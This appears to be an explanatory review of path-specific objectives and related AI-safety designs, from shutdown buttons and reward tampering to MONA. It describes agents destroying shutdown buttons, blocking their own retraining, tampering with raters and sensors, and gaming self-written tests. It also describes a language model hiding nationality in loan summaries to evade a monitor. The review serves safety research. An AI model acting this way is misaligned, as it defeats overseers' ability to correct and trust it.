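Farquhar and colleagues argue that the modified diagram describes the agent's incentives, even though the real diagram still contains the path from posts through opinions to clicks, because incentives depend on what the agent is optimising. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is optimal for ordinary reward in the modified one.

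We can reach the same conclusion without cutting anything by drawing the user's opinions as two nodes, as Carey does for the recommender. One node stands for the opinions she really forms, and the other for the opinions she would have formed after seeing inert posts. The recommender's choice affects only the first node, and only the second affects the reward, so neither lies on a path from decision to utility. The clicks in this diagram are hypothetical, because they come from a user whose opinions the recommender has not influenced. The recommender still has an incentive to control these clicks, so it keeps looking for posts she would like. As Carey puts it, the agent's task amounts to "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

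The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this kind of hypothetical utility to test whether the incentive is present. A path-specific objective has the agent maximise that utility.

The proposition also applies to intention. Farquhar and colleagues call an agent's influence on a delicate state intentional if the agent has an incentive to exert it. They follow a formal definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which requires the influence to be part of the reason for choosing the policy. Carey proves that intentional influence, defined this way, has the same graphical criterion as the incentive. A recommender that is optimal for the path-specific objective therefore cannot intend to change a user's opinions, though it may still change them.

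This all assumes that the agent is optimal for the objective and that the arrows in the causal model are correct. If training produces an agent that has learned to pursue real clicks instead of hypothetical ones, the proof does not apply to it.

### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts on the way, the reward is 1 and the episode ends. If it tries the short path, nothing happens while the person is in the way, but it earns 10 and the episode ends if the person is in the river. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself.

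An agent that maximises ordinary reward would earn 1 by taking the long path and 0 + 10 = 10 by barging and then taking the short path, so it barges.

The obvious remedy is to penalise barging. The paper uses a penalty of 11 to define an "oracle" return, the return the designers would have specified if they could have included everything they cared about. By this measure the ordinary agent's behaviour is worth −11 + 10 = −1 and the long path is still worth 1, so an agent trained on the oracle return would take the long path. The penalty must be above 9 to make the long path better. With a penalty of 5, barging would be worth 5 and the agent would still do it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty works here, because a person's position is not really subtle. They chose the case for its simplicity, and the method is for states where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

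A path-specific objective with the simplest default assumes that the person stays where he is. He starts on the short path, so the agent scores every plan as if he will remain there. The long path scores 1, and the short path scores 0 because he is in the way. Barging also scores 0, and the short path would still score 0 afterwards, since he hasn't moved in the modified model. The agent therefore takes the long path and earns 1 by both the ordinary measure and the oracle's.

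If delay doesn't lower the score, barging first and then taking the long path also scores 1, so the agent is indifferent between doing that and taking the long path at once. Any discount on later rewards breaks the tie in favour of leaving the person alone. A penalty for barging would also break it, even one as small as 0.01, because the penalty no longer has to outweigh a gain of 9. A path-specific objective may therefore be most useful in combination with a rough penalty, when designers can say that an action is bad but not how bad.

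The agent behaves differently if the person is already in the river, whether he fell in or the agent knocked him in by accident. At its next decision, the agent scores the paths using his present position, which is now the river. The short path scores 10 and the long path 1, so the agent takes the short path. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the person's position was set before this decision and the agent can't change it by choosing differently now.

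The agent can't exploit this by barging at the first step to clear the path for the second, because the score for the first step assumes that the person stays on the path throughout and so excludes the later 10. But a training method that credited the first action with the reward the agent actually collected at the second step would restore the incentive to barge.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this flexibility with an agent that takes a random action 10 percent of the time. It occasionally barges by mistake, and then deliberately takes the short path.

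| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Reward with barging penalised by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 (as published) | 0.9 (as published) |

The published 1.43 is hard to reproduce from the rule as stated. If the agent picks uniformly among the three actions when it acts at random, it takes its intended action with probability 28/30 and each of the others with probability 1/30. Write $V_r$ for the reward it can expect when the person is in the river, and $V_p$ for when he is on the path. Then

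$$V_r = \tfrac{28}{30}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{30}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{30}V_r, \qquad V_p = \tfrac{28}{30}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{30}V_p + \tfrac{1}{30}V_r$$

which gives $V_r \approx 9.69$ and $V_p \approx 1.30$. The same calculation with the penalty included gives about 0.92, which agrees with the published 0.9. The discrepancy in the first figure does not affect the argument.

Once the agent has knocked the person in, it can't undo the penalty of 11. Taking the short path then brings the total to −1, while taking the long path brings it to −10 and doesn't help the person. By the calculation above, an agent that still tried for the long path would average about 0.63 on the oracle return, against 0.92 for one that adapts. Farquhar and colleagues say that adapting is what we want in many cases, which seems right if the two paths are the only options.

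But suppose there were a fourth action, pulling the person out, which gave no reward. The path-specific agent would have no reason to choose it. An agent with an impact measure, which penalises it according to how far the state ends up from a baseline, would have a reason if the person were on dry land in the baseline. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, sum up an impact measure as "(Try to) avoid change" and a path-specific objective as "Don't try to change".

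Carey points out that an impact measure gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, since the agent gains by keeping it near the baseline. That is welcome when someone is in the river. It is more troubling with political opinions, because the agent would have a reason to hold users to the views the baseline gives them, even when they would have changed their minds without its help. Carey therefore recommends an impact measure where designers have a clear idea of how the state should behave and want the agent to defend it, for example against content creators trying to radicalise users. A path-specific objective suits cases where users should be free to change and the worry is that the agent will change them on purpose.

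## Choosing the baseline and estimating the blocked effect

Designers who use a path-specific objective have to estimate what the delicate state would have been under the default, because they can observe it only if the agent takes the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so.

### Three baselines

Write $\bar z$ for the filled-in value of the delicate state $n$ steps from now, and $s_t$ and $z_t$ for the robust and delicate parts of the world at present. With a policy baseline, the designers choose a default policy $\bar\pi$ that they trust and simulate what would happen under it:

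$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that $\bar z$ is a random draw. The simulation picks an action with the default policy, moves both parts of the world forward one step, and repeats this $n$ times. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a model of how the whole system responds to the default policy. In their simulated recommender, the default policy recommends topics at random.

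A state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state changes by itself:

$$\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

The designers no longer have to model the agent's actions, but they must know how the state tends to drift. For the simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

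The simplest option is to freeze the delicate state at its present value:

$$\bar z = z_t$$

This only requires a measurement of the state today, along with some reason to expect that it would not change much anyway.

These options can lead to different choices. Suppose a recommender can sign a user up for a political or a gardening newsletter, and earns a reward if she clicks on the issue that arrives in four weeks. The delicate state is her interest in politics, which is now 0.40 and equals the probability that she clicks on an issue of the political newsletter. She clicks on an issue of the gardening newsletter with probability 0.50, regardless of her interest in politics. An election is coming, and surveys of people who do not use the site suggest that interest in politics is rising by 0.05 a week.

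| How the designers fill in her interest | Her interest in four weeks | Score, political | Score, gardening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Gardening |
| Drift rule from the surveys | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Political |
| Default policy: equal space for every topic | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Gardening |
| Default policy: newest posts first | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Political |

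Freezing her interest leaves out the effect of the election. The drift rule includes it, but describes someone who never visits the site. The two default policies give different results because a page that shows the newest posts first is mostly about politics during an election, while equal space for every topic keeps showing her sport and cooking. More data about this user would make each row more accurate, but the designers would still have to decide which default is acceptable. Defining harm requires the same choice.

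The formula freezes the state as it is at each decision, but Farquhar and colleagues also mention using the initial state. After a year, a recommender that used the initial state would still be choosing newsletters based on the interests a reader had when she signed up. One that used the present state would adapt as her interests changed, but it would also start each month from whatever interest the last newsletter had left her with, so unintended changes could accumulate.

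### What the filled-in value may depend on

Whichever baseline the designers use, $\bar z$ must not depend on anything downstream of the action the agent is choosing. Otherwise, a path again runs from the action through the filled-in value to the score, and the graphical criterion no longer rules out an incentive.

The dependence can be indirect. Suppose the designers choose equal space for every topic as the default, which would not sign the user up for anything, but their simulation starts from tomorrow's state instead of today's. If the recommender signs her up for the political newsletter today, tomorrow's state includes the subscription, and the simulation predicts an interest in politics of 0.75 instead of 0.45. The political newsletter then scores 0.75 and beats gardening, entirely because it changes her interest in politics.

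A drift rule can fail in the same way if the designers refit it every month to data from the recommender's own users. This month's posts change users' opinions, those opinions change next month's rule, and the rule changes later scores. A recommender that plans more than a month ahead could therefore gain by changing opinions now. In the extreme case, the designers fill in whatever the agent's own behaviour would actually produce. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this restores the ordinary objective, including its incentive.

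They also require that the filled-in value not depend on the agent's current policy, because the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges assume that the rules of the environment stay the same while the agent learns. If the baseline followed the current policy, each improvement in the policy would change those rules.

A baseline that is merely inaccurate creates no incentive to change the user's interest, but it can still lead to that change. Suppose the simulation starts from the right state but predicts an interest of 0.60 instead of 0.45. The recommender uses 0.60 to score both newsletters, so it gains nothing by changing the user's interest. But it now picks the political newsletter, which it would have rejected with an accurate baseline. If that newsletter raises her interest to 0.80, her interest changes as much as it would have under a recommender with an incentive to change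 it.

So accuracy and independence can conflict. The faulty simulation that began a day late predicted an interest of 0.75, which is much closer to the real 0.80 than the correct baseline of 0.45 is. An engineer who judged baselines by how well they predicted users' actual opinions would choose the faulty one, which restores the incentive.

### Why experiments may not reveal the effect

A path-specific effect combines two courses of action for the same person. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, separate questions about what will happen if someone acts from questions about what would have happened if she had acted differently. Their examples are whether braking hard will avoid an accident and whether braking hard prevented one. Test drives can answer the first question, but the second compares the same drive with and without hard braking,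 and nobody can observe both.

Some path-specific effects can still be worked out from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove which ones. They call an effect identifiable if any two models with the same causal graph that agree on the result of every possible experiment also agree on the effect. When each variable has its own independent random input, as in the models used here, an effect fails this test if and only if the graph contains a recanting witness, like membership in the discussion-group example. Formally, this is a variable $R$, other than the action itself, with

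- a permitted path from the action to $R$,
- a permitted path from $R$ to the outcome, and
- a blocked path from $R$ to the outcome.

The name suggests a witness who tells a different story along each path to the outcome.

Their medical example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In their graph, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can show what AZT would do if patients took painkillers as though they had not been given AZT. Experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. Answering it would require pneumonia to be at its level with AZT for the direct route and at its level without AZT for the route through antibiotics.

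The recommender that suggests a discussion group has the same problem. Leaving out the suggestion itself, the graph has three variables, which are membership, opinions and clicks:

$$\text{suggestion} \to \text{membership} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{membership} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers block the arrow from membership to opinions. To see why experiments then fail, suppose that some users ignore the suggestion and others join without it. Members become angry and everyone else stays calm. Users who are members or angry always click, and calm non-members click half the time. The table shows two possible populations, each with three equally common types of user. The example relabels a counterexample from the proof by Avin and colleagues.

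| Type of user | Population A, article suggested | Population A, group suggested | Population B, article suggested | Population B, group suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Joins | Joins | Stays out | Joins |
| Second | Stays out | Joins | Stays out | Joins |
| Third | Stays out | Stays out | Joins | Stays out |

In both populations, a third of users join after the article and two thirds after the group suggestion. Click rates are also the same, at 2/3 after the article and 5/6 after the group suggestion. Forcing people to join, or somehow setting their opinions, would not reveal a difference either, because membership and opinions affect clicks the same way in both populations.

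The path-specific scores do differ. The designers want to score each user with the membership she would have after the group suggestion and the opinions she would have after the article. In population A, the first two types are members and always click, while the third is a calm non-member and clicks half the time, so the average is 5/6. In population B, the third type is also a non-member, but she is angry because she would have joined after the article. Everyone therefore clicks, and the average is 1. Subtracting the default score of 2/3 gives a path-specific effect of 1/6 in population A and 1/3 in population B. If a podcast had an effect of 1/4 that did not involve membership or opinions, the recommender should suggest the podcast in population A and the group in population B.

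The score depends on how the two memberships go together in the same person:

$$\sum_{m,\,m'} y(m, m')\; P(M_a = m,\ M_{\bar a} = m')$$

Here $y(m,m')$ is the click rate of someone with membership $m$ and the opinions that membership $m'$ would produce, $a$ is the group suggestion, and $\bar a$ is the article. Experiments can reveal $y$ and how many people join after each suggestion, but not the joint probability, because each user receives only one suggestion at a time.

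This also explains why Avin and colleagues exempt linear models. If membership and anger each added a fixed amount to the click rate, the average rate would depend only on how many people were members and how many were angry, and experiments can measure both numbers. The discussion group's effects in the earlier example were additive in this way.

Recanting witnesses are normal when an agent acts repeatedly. The robust state at the next step depends on the agent's action and affects later rewards, and the designers have cut its arrow into the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot identify the objective, except for effects over a single step. Their statement of the theorem has a misplaced negation, which makes an effect unidentifiable when there is no recanting witness, but they apply the theorem correctly.

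### Assumptions that give an answer

A simulator removes the problem for simulated users. The designers can keep a simulated user's random inputs fixed, run the simulation once with each suggestion, and record both memberships. But they still have to choose which population to simulate. Simulators of population A and population B would both match every experiment on real people, yet lead to different recommended actions. A simulator identifies the effect for real users only if its assumptions about them are correct.

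Another option is to assume that the two memberships are independent, meaning that whether someone would join after the group suggestion is unrelated to whether she would join after the article. The chance that she would stay out in both cases is then 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Only users who would stay out in both cases click half the time, so the average is 8/9 and the path-specific effect is 2/9, or about 0.22, which favours the podcast. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because people who like joining groups presumably do so with or without a suggestion.

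Some statisticians estimate a different quantity, in which each user gets opinions drawn at random from those of similar people under the default, instead of the opinions she herself would have had. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) call such effects interventional in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*. If we draw opinions separately from membership, the example again gives 2/9, and experiments are now enough to calculate it. The formulas for the policy and state baselines also draw $\bar z$ from a distribution, so a designer who implements them literally may be computing something closer to this quantity than to the definition. A random draw still removes the incentive, because it does not depend on the action. But drawing opinions separately breaks the link between a user's membership and her opinions, and Dolmatov and colleagues note that separate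 draws are most relevant when that kind of link is weak.

Farquhar and colleagues also mention that milder assumptions could sometimes bound the effect. In the example, the model alone is enough to bound it. The proportion of users who would stay out in both cases must lie between 0 and 1/3, so the effect lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Populations A and B are the two extremes. In any population, a podcast worth 0.4 would beat the group and one worth 0.1 would lose to it. For a podcast worth 0.25, the designers would need a further rule, such as choosing the action with the better worst case.

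The do-calculus, the standard set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from data, does not cover nested quantities like these. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, extend it to path-specific effects among people who share some observed characteristics. An agent needs these conditional effects because it scores its actions given what it has observed.

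### Learning a policy from patient records

Medical researchers have used path-specific effects to choose actions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) introduced methods for using these effects to match actions to individuals, and Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) applied such methods to HIV treatment in Nigeria in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*. Their data cover more than 50,000 previously untreated patients who started one of five standard drug regimens. A drug can work well chemically but still fail because its side effects make patients miss doses. Nabi and colleagues looked for the policy that would most improve patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune function, if side effects and missed doses stayed as they would be under a reference treatment.

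For a single decision, let $W$ be the patient's characteristics, $M$ the side effects and missed doses, $Y$ the outcome, $a'$ the reference treatment and $f$ the policy. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{f(W),\,M_{a'}}\big] = \sum_{w,m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(w), m, w]\; p(m \mid a', w)\; p(w)$$

The records supply each factor on the right. The middle one comes from similar patients who took the reference treatment, and the first comes from patients who took the candidate drug and had the same side effects and missed doses. No patient has to receive both treatments, but the records must include whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and later health.

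With two decisions, one of their methods works backwards from the second. It fits a model that predicts the outcome from each patient's history and treatment, and weights patients by

$$\frac{p(M \mid \text{reference treatment}, \text{history})}{p(M \mid \text{actual treatment}, \text{history})}$$

Suppose a patient on a harsh drug missed many doses, which happens to 40 percent of similar patients on that drug but would happen to only 10 percent on the reference treatment. The method gives her a weight of one quarter, the ratio of 10 percent to 40 percent. After this weighting, patients miss doses about as often as they would on the reference treatment, and the method chooses the drug with the best predicted outcome for the second decision. It then repeats the process for the first decision, assuming the second will be optimal.

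| Method | Path-specific policy, log CD4 (95% interval) | Ordinary policy, log CD4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, modelling each stage | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Two decisions, weighted regression | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| One decision, search over thresholds | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| One decision, modelling treatment contrasts | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

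The treatments that patients actually received gave 5.64 over two decisions and 5.54 over one. Nabi and colleagues conclude that policies aimed at the direct effect have better outcomes, but the table is weak evidence for this because the intervals overlap in every row and the last row shows the opposite. No policy can beat the best ordinary policy on patients' real outcomes, since those are what it maximises. A higher figure for the path-specific policy must therefore come from estimation error or from the hypothetical condition that patients tolerate every drug as they would the reference treatment. The largest figure, 7.34, also looks implausible. If these are natural logarithms, it corresponds to a CD4 count of about 1,540, above the paper's normal range of 500 to 1,500, whereas the observed 5.64 corresponds to about 280.

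The results show that blocking a route can change the decisions. In the search over thresholds, the policy assigned patients to one of two drug groups according to their CD4 count. The best threshold was 250 for the ordinary policy and 550 for the path-specific one.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the work of Nabi and colleagues as confined to a single time step, but most of its methods extend to any number of decisions. Its graph is simpler in another respect: it has no recanting witness, because Nabi and colleagues block only the direct arrows from treatments to side effects and missed doses. They leave open the route by which a first drug improves a patient's health, which then changes how reliably she takes the second. That suits their purpose, but a recommender's designers have to block the corresponding route, from membership to opinions.

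*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes the analysis of direct and indirect effects as well developed for single-stage problems, but lists less work on sequential ones, including a 2023 paper by Ge and colleagues on reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers another 2023 framework, which splits an action's long-run effect into direct and mediated parts. This split helps explain why a policy works, but using one of the parts to choose a policy is a further step. The survey also raises the question of whether a route measured under one policy will behave the same way under another, which matters for any agent whose policy changes as it learns.

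Dolmatov and colleagues choose treatments with one route excluded, and they apply their estimators to the allocation of kidneys from donors with hepatitis C. Their method handles a single decision and several intermediate variables, whose causal order may be unknown. To exclude the route through one of these variables, they have to assume that the treatment's effect along the other routes does not depend on the value that variable would have had under the reference treatment. They call this a strong assumption and recommend the method for data in which the excluded variable is only weakly related to the others. The assumption would be hard to defend in the recommender example, because people become angry as a result of joining the group.

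## Blocking the route through the reward mechanism and the overseer

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces it, such as a program, a sensor or a person who rates its work. Between 2016 and 2021, several researchers proposed designs that remove the agent's gain from interfering instead of adding a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues interpret these designs as path-specific objectives that differ mainly in what they substitute for the mechanism. This comparison is theoretical, since their experiments cover only the barging example and a simulated recommender.

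### A shutdown button

The earliest of these designs comes from Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, who formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. An agent's action $A$ affects an outcome $C$ directly and also through a channel $B$, which might be the source code of its reward program or the state of a shutdown button. Taylor cuts the arrow from $A$ to $B$. The agent calculates $B$ from one random draw of its action and the outcome from a second, independent draw:

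$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\ \ A' \sim d',\ \ B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\ \ C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

Here $d$ is the mix of actions the agent uses, and $d'$ is an alternative mix. The mix $d$ is optimal if no alternative scores higher while $B$ still follows $d$, so the baseline is the agent's own behaviour.

Taylor's example is an agent that can make paperclips or shut down. If the button is not pressed, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button is pressed, its utility is 10 if it shuts down immediately, 5 if it pressed the button itself and then shuts down, and 0 otherwise.

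| Action | Button | Actual utility | Score if the button is down anyway | Score if the button is up anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Goes down, because humans press it | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button because that earns 9. Under Taylor's objective, no single action is optimal. If the agent always makes paperclips, the button goes down, and the agent would then score more by shutting down at once. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays up, and the agent would then score more by making paperclips. The only solution is to do each half the time. The agent then expects 5 from either action, compared with 4.5 from destroying the button and 2.5 from pressing it.

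So the agent leaves the button alone, but it doesn't behave sensibly. Its actual utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips when humans will stop it and shuts down when nobody wants it to. If the designers fixed a default in advance, the agent would be more predictable but no more useful. For example, if the default is to shut down at once, the agent assumes the button will stay up and makes ten paperclips, and the humans stop it.

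Taylor also describes a ten-step version, in which humans press the button after the eighth paperclip and the agent can see whether they have. If they press it, the agent's utility is the number of steps it spends switched off. A commenter on Taylor's post works out a solution in which the agent shuts down at the start with probability 4/9, and otherwise makes paperclips until humans press the button. The agent expects a utility of about 5.6 but actually gets about 1.1, whereas destroying the button first would give it 9.

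*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests treating $B$ as independent of the action when calculating expected utility. But the probability that the button is pressed depends on what the agent does, so the calculation still needs a distribution over actions, and the designers again have to choose a default.

Another of Taylor's readers found that the agent ignores warnings. Suppose a coin toss determines whether humans will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. It gets 3 for a paperclip if the button is pressed, 2 for a staple if it isn't, and 0 otherwise. Following the coin would earn 2.5 on average. But Taylor's calculation samples the button press independently of the coin the agent saw, so the chance of a press is always one half. A paperclip then scores 1.5 and a staple scores 1, so the agent always makes paperclips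 and earns only 1.5 on average. It would also ignore a human reaching for the button. The problem comes from this baseline. The policy and state baselines of Farquhar and colleagues start from the present state of the world, which here includes the coin, so their agent would follow it.

An agent that ignores its effect through a shutdown request gains nothing by causing or preventing the request, so it is called causally indifferent to it. Safe shutdown requires much more than this. Carey models the problem with causal influence diagrams called shutdown games, and proves that an agent will not harm its human overseer if the agent is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

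Causal indifference does not guarantee obedience. An agent that gets a reward of 1 per paperclip, whether or not anyone asks it to stop, has no reason to influence the request but no reason to comply with it either. Carey also warns that an agent may copy itself and so keep affecting the world after it shuts down. If the copies make more paperclips, the agent gains from making them through a route that bypasses the request, which indifference does not block. The agent also has no reason to help the overseer stay vigilant. It won't falsify its logs to avoid a shutdown request, but it won't keep logs at all if doing so takes time away from making paperclips.

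### The program that computes the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) considers agents that can change their own reward function. Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 1 for each day that it cleans the flat, but could spend a day rewriting its reward program to give 100 a day for doing nothing. Its actions can affect the reward by one route through the flat and another through the program. Over ten days, cleaning yields a total reward of 10, and rewriting the program yields 900.

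Under current-reward-function optimisation, the robot scores future states with its current program. This removes the arrow from its actions to the program and uses the frozen baseline from the previous section. The robot then has no reason to rewrite the program, because doing so would lose it a day of cleaning and score at most 9.

Whether this removes the whole incentive depends on how the robot predicts its own later behaviour. Suppose the designers plan to turn it into a cook tomorrow, and it could spend today blocking the update. If it expects to obey the new program, cleaning today scores 1 under the current program, and the days afterwards score nothing. Blocking the update and then cleaning for nine days scores 9, so it blocks the update. Its action today can still affect the flat by changing the program and therefore its later actions.

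Farquhar and colleagues' construction also closes this route, because it uses the current program wherever anything depends on the program, including in the robot's later decisions. The robot then expects to keep cleaning whether or not it blocks the update, so it gains nothing by blocking it. But this expectation is false, so the robot may prepare for cleaning it won't do, for example by buying a year's supply of detergent the day before the update makes it a cook.

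Freezing the reward function also gives the robot no reason to learn what its owner wants, since it plans as if its goals will never change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' other proposal, counterfactual reward, allows such learning. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent scores its actions with the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, similarly require that the agent's actions cannot influence how it learns its reward function. They propose a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Both designs remove the arrow from the agent's actions to the reward function it learns.

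Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for cleaning if its owner asks it to clean, and 4 for cooking if she asks it to cook. Without prompting, she would ask it to cook. An ordinary agent could get 10 by remarking on the dust, which makes her ask for cleaning instead. An agent with a counterfactual reward scores its actions by the request she would have made without the remark. Cooking scores 4 and cleaning scores 0, so the agent gains nothing by making the remark.

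The two baselines give different results if the owner speaks only when asked. If the baseline is inaction, the robot has no request to learn from. A default policy of asking an open question would produce a request, but the designers then have to decide which questions count as open. If the robot has already mentioned the dust, it also has to estimate what she would have said if it hadn't, which is as hard as estimating a user's uninfluenced opinions.

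Farquhar and colleagues point out that both designs assume the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This is more plausible for a program on a chip than for a person's wishes. If a robot influences its owner to want a clean flat, she may start cleaning it herself, and the robot then benefits from her change of mind by another route. A path-specific objective does not need this assumption, because it uses her uninfluenced wishes both to predict her behaviour and to compute the reward.

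### Approval for an action the agent did not take

If a human overseer rates the agent's actions, an action can affect its own rating by interfering with the overseer or her equipment. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) proposes that the agent draw two actions from its policy, one to carry out and another for the overseer to rate. This cuts the arrow from the rated action to the feedback mechanism, because only the action the agent carries out can interfere with the mechanism. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own.

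Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering makes the overseer's screen show 10 for whatever she is rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, tampering gets 10 and honesty gets 1. Now suppose the agent carries out a tampering action with probability $q$, and the overseer rates an independent draw. The average ratings are

$$\text{honest: } (1-q)\cdot 1 + 10q \qquad\qquad \text{tampering: } (1-q)\cdot 0 + 10q$$

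Honesty averages $1-q$ more than tampering, so the agent learns to be honest. The signal is weak if the agent already tampers often. At $q = 0.9$, honesty averages 9.1 and tampering 9.0.

This works because the tampering raised every rating equally. Suppose it instead makes the screen show 10 for tampering actions and 0 for honest ones. If the agent tampers with probability $q$, tampering averages $10q$ and honesty $1-q$, so tampering has the higher average whenever the agent tampers more than one time in eleven. Each improvement in the agent's average rating then makes it tamper more. No single tampering action raises its own rating, but frequent tampering raises the average rating of tampering actions. This happens because the baseline depends on the agent's current policy, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against. Decoupling therefore removes the incentive for a single tampering action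 but does not reliably prevent a policy of tampering.

Context swapping moves a group of agents between environments at each step. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this also only weakens the incentive, because each agent eventually returns to an environment it has influenced.

### Leaving out the future

The designs above require someone to identify the mechanism that needs protection and decide how it would have behaved without interference. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, avoids both tasks. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, led the Google DeepMind team that published it in January 2025. When MONA scores an action, it leaves out all later rewards:

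$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Leaving out later rewards blocks the route through later states at its last step. The agent's action can still change tomorrow's world, including the program that computes tomorrow's reward, but tomorrow's reward no longer counts towards the score for today's action. This blocks harmless routes as well as harmful ones, so the overseer's approval has to replace what the agent would otherwise learn from results.

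*MONA* reports three experiments that compare its method with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The reward for the code depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes, so an agent trained in the ordinary way can gain reward by writing easy tests.

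After about 500 training steps, it did this consistently. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward during training, but its code did better on held-out tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

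The second test shows how an agent can pass information to itself. The agent rewrites a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on its rewrite. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow predicts the correct answer 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. The agent gets 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so its highest possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

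Ordinary training raised the agent's score above 0.4, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but said that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. Changing only the nationality on applications greatly lowered this agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4 and did not fall when the researchers changed the nationality.

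The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid them. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The test therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes them.

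The third test, Camera Dropbox, involves tampering with a sensor. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can block the camera with one box and then push in both. In this test, the overseer's approval is calculated from how well a policy that behaves as intended would do from the next state.

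*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact rates from data the original team released and adds small experiments in which a trained model gives the approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

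The first two rows show a large difference. The team also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behaviour. This suggests MONA works by changing what the agent gains, not only by keeping it from discovering the trick.

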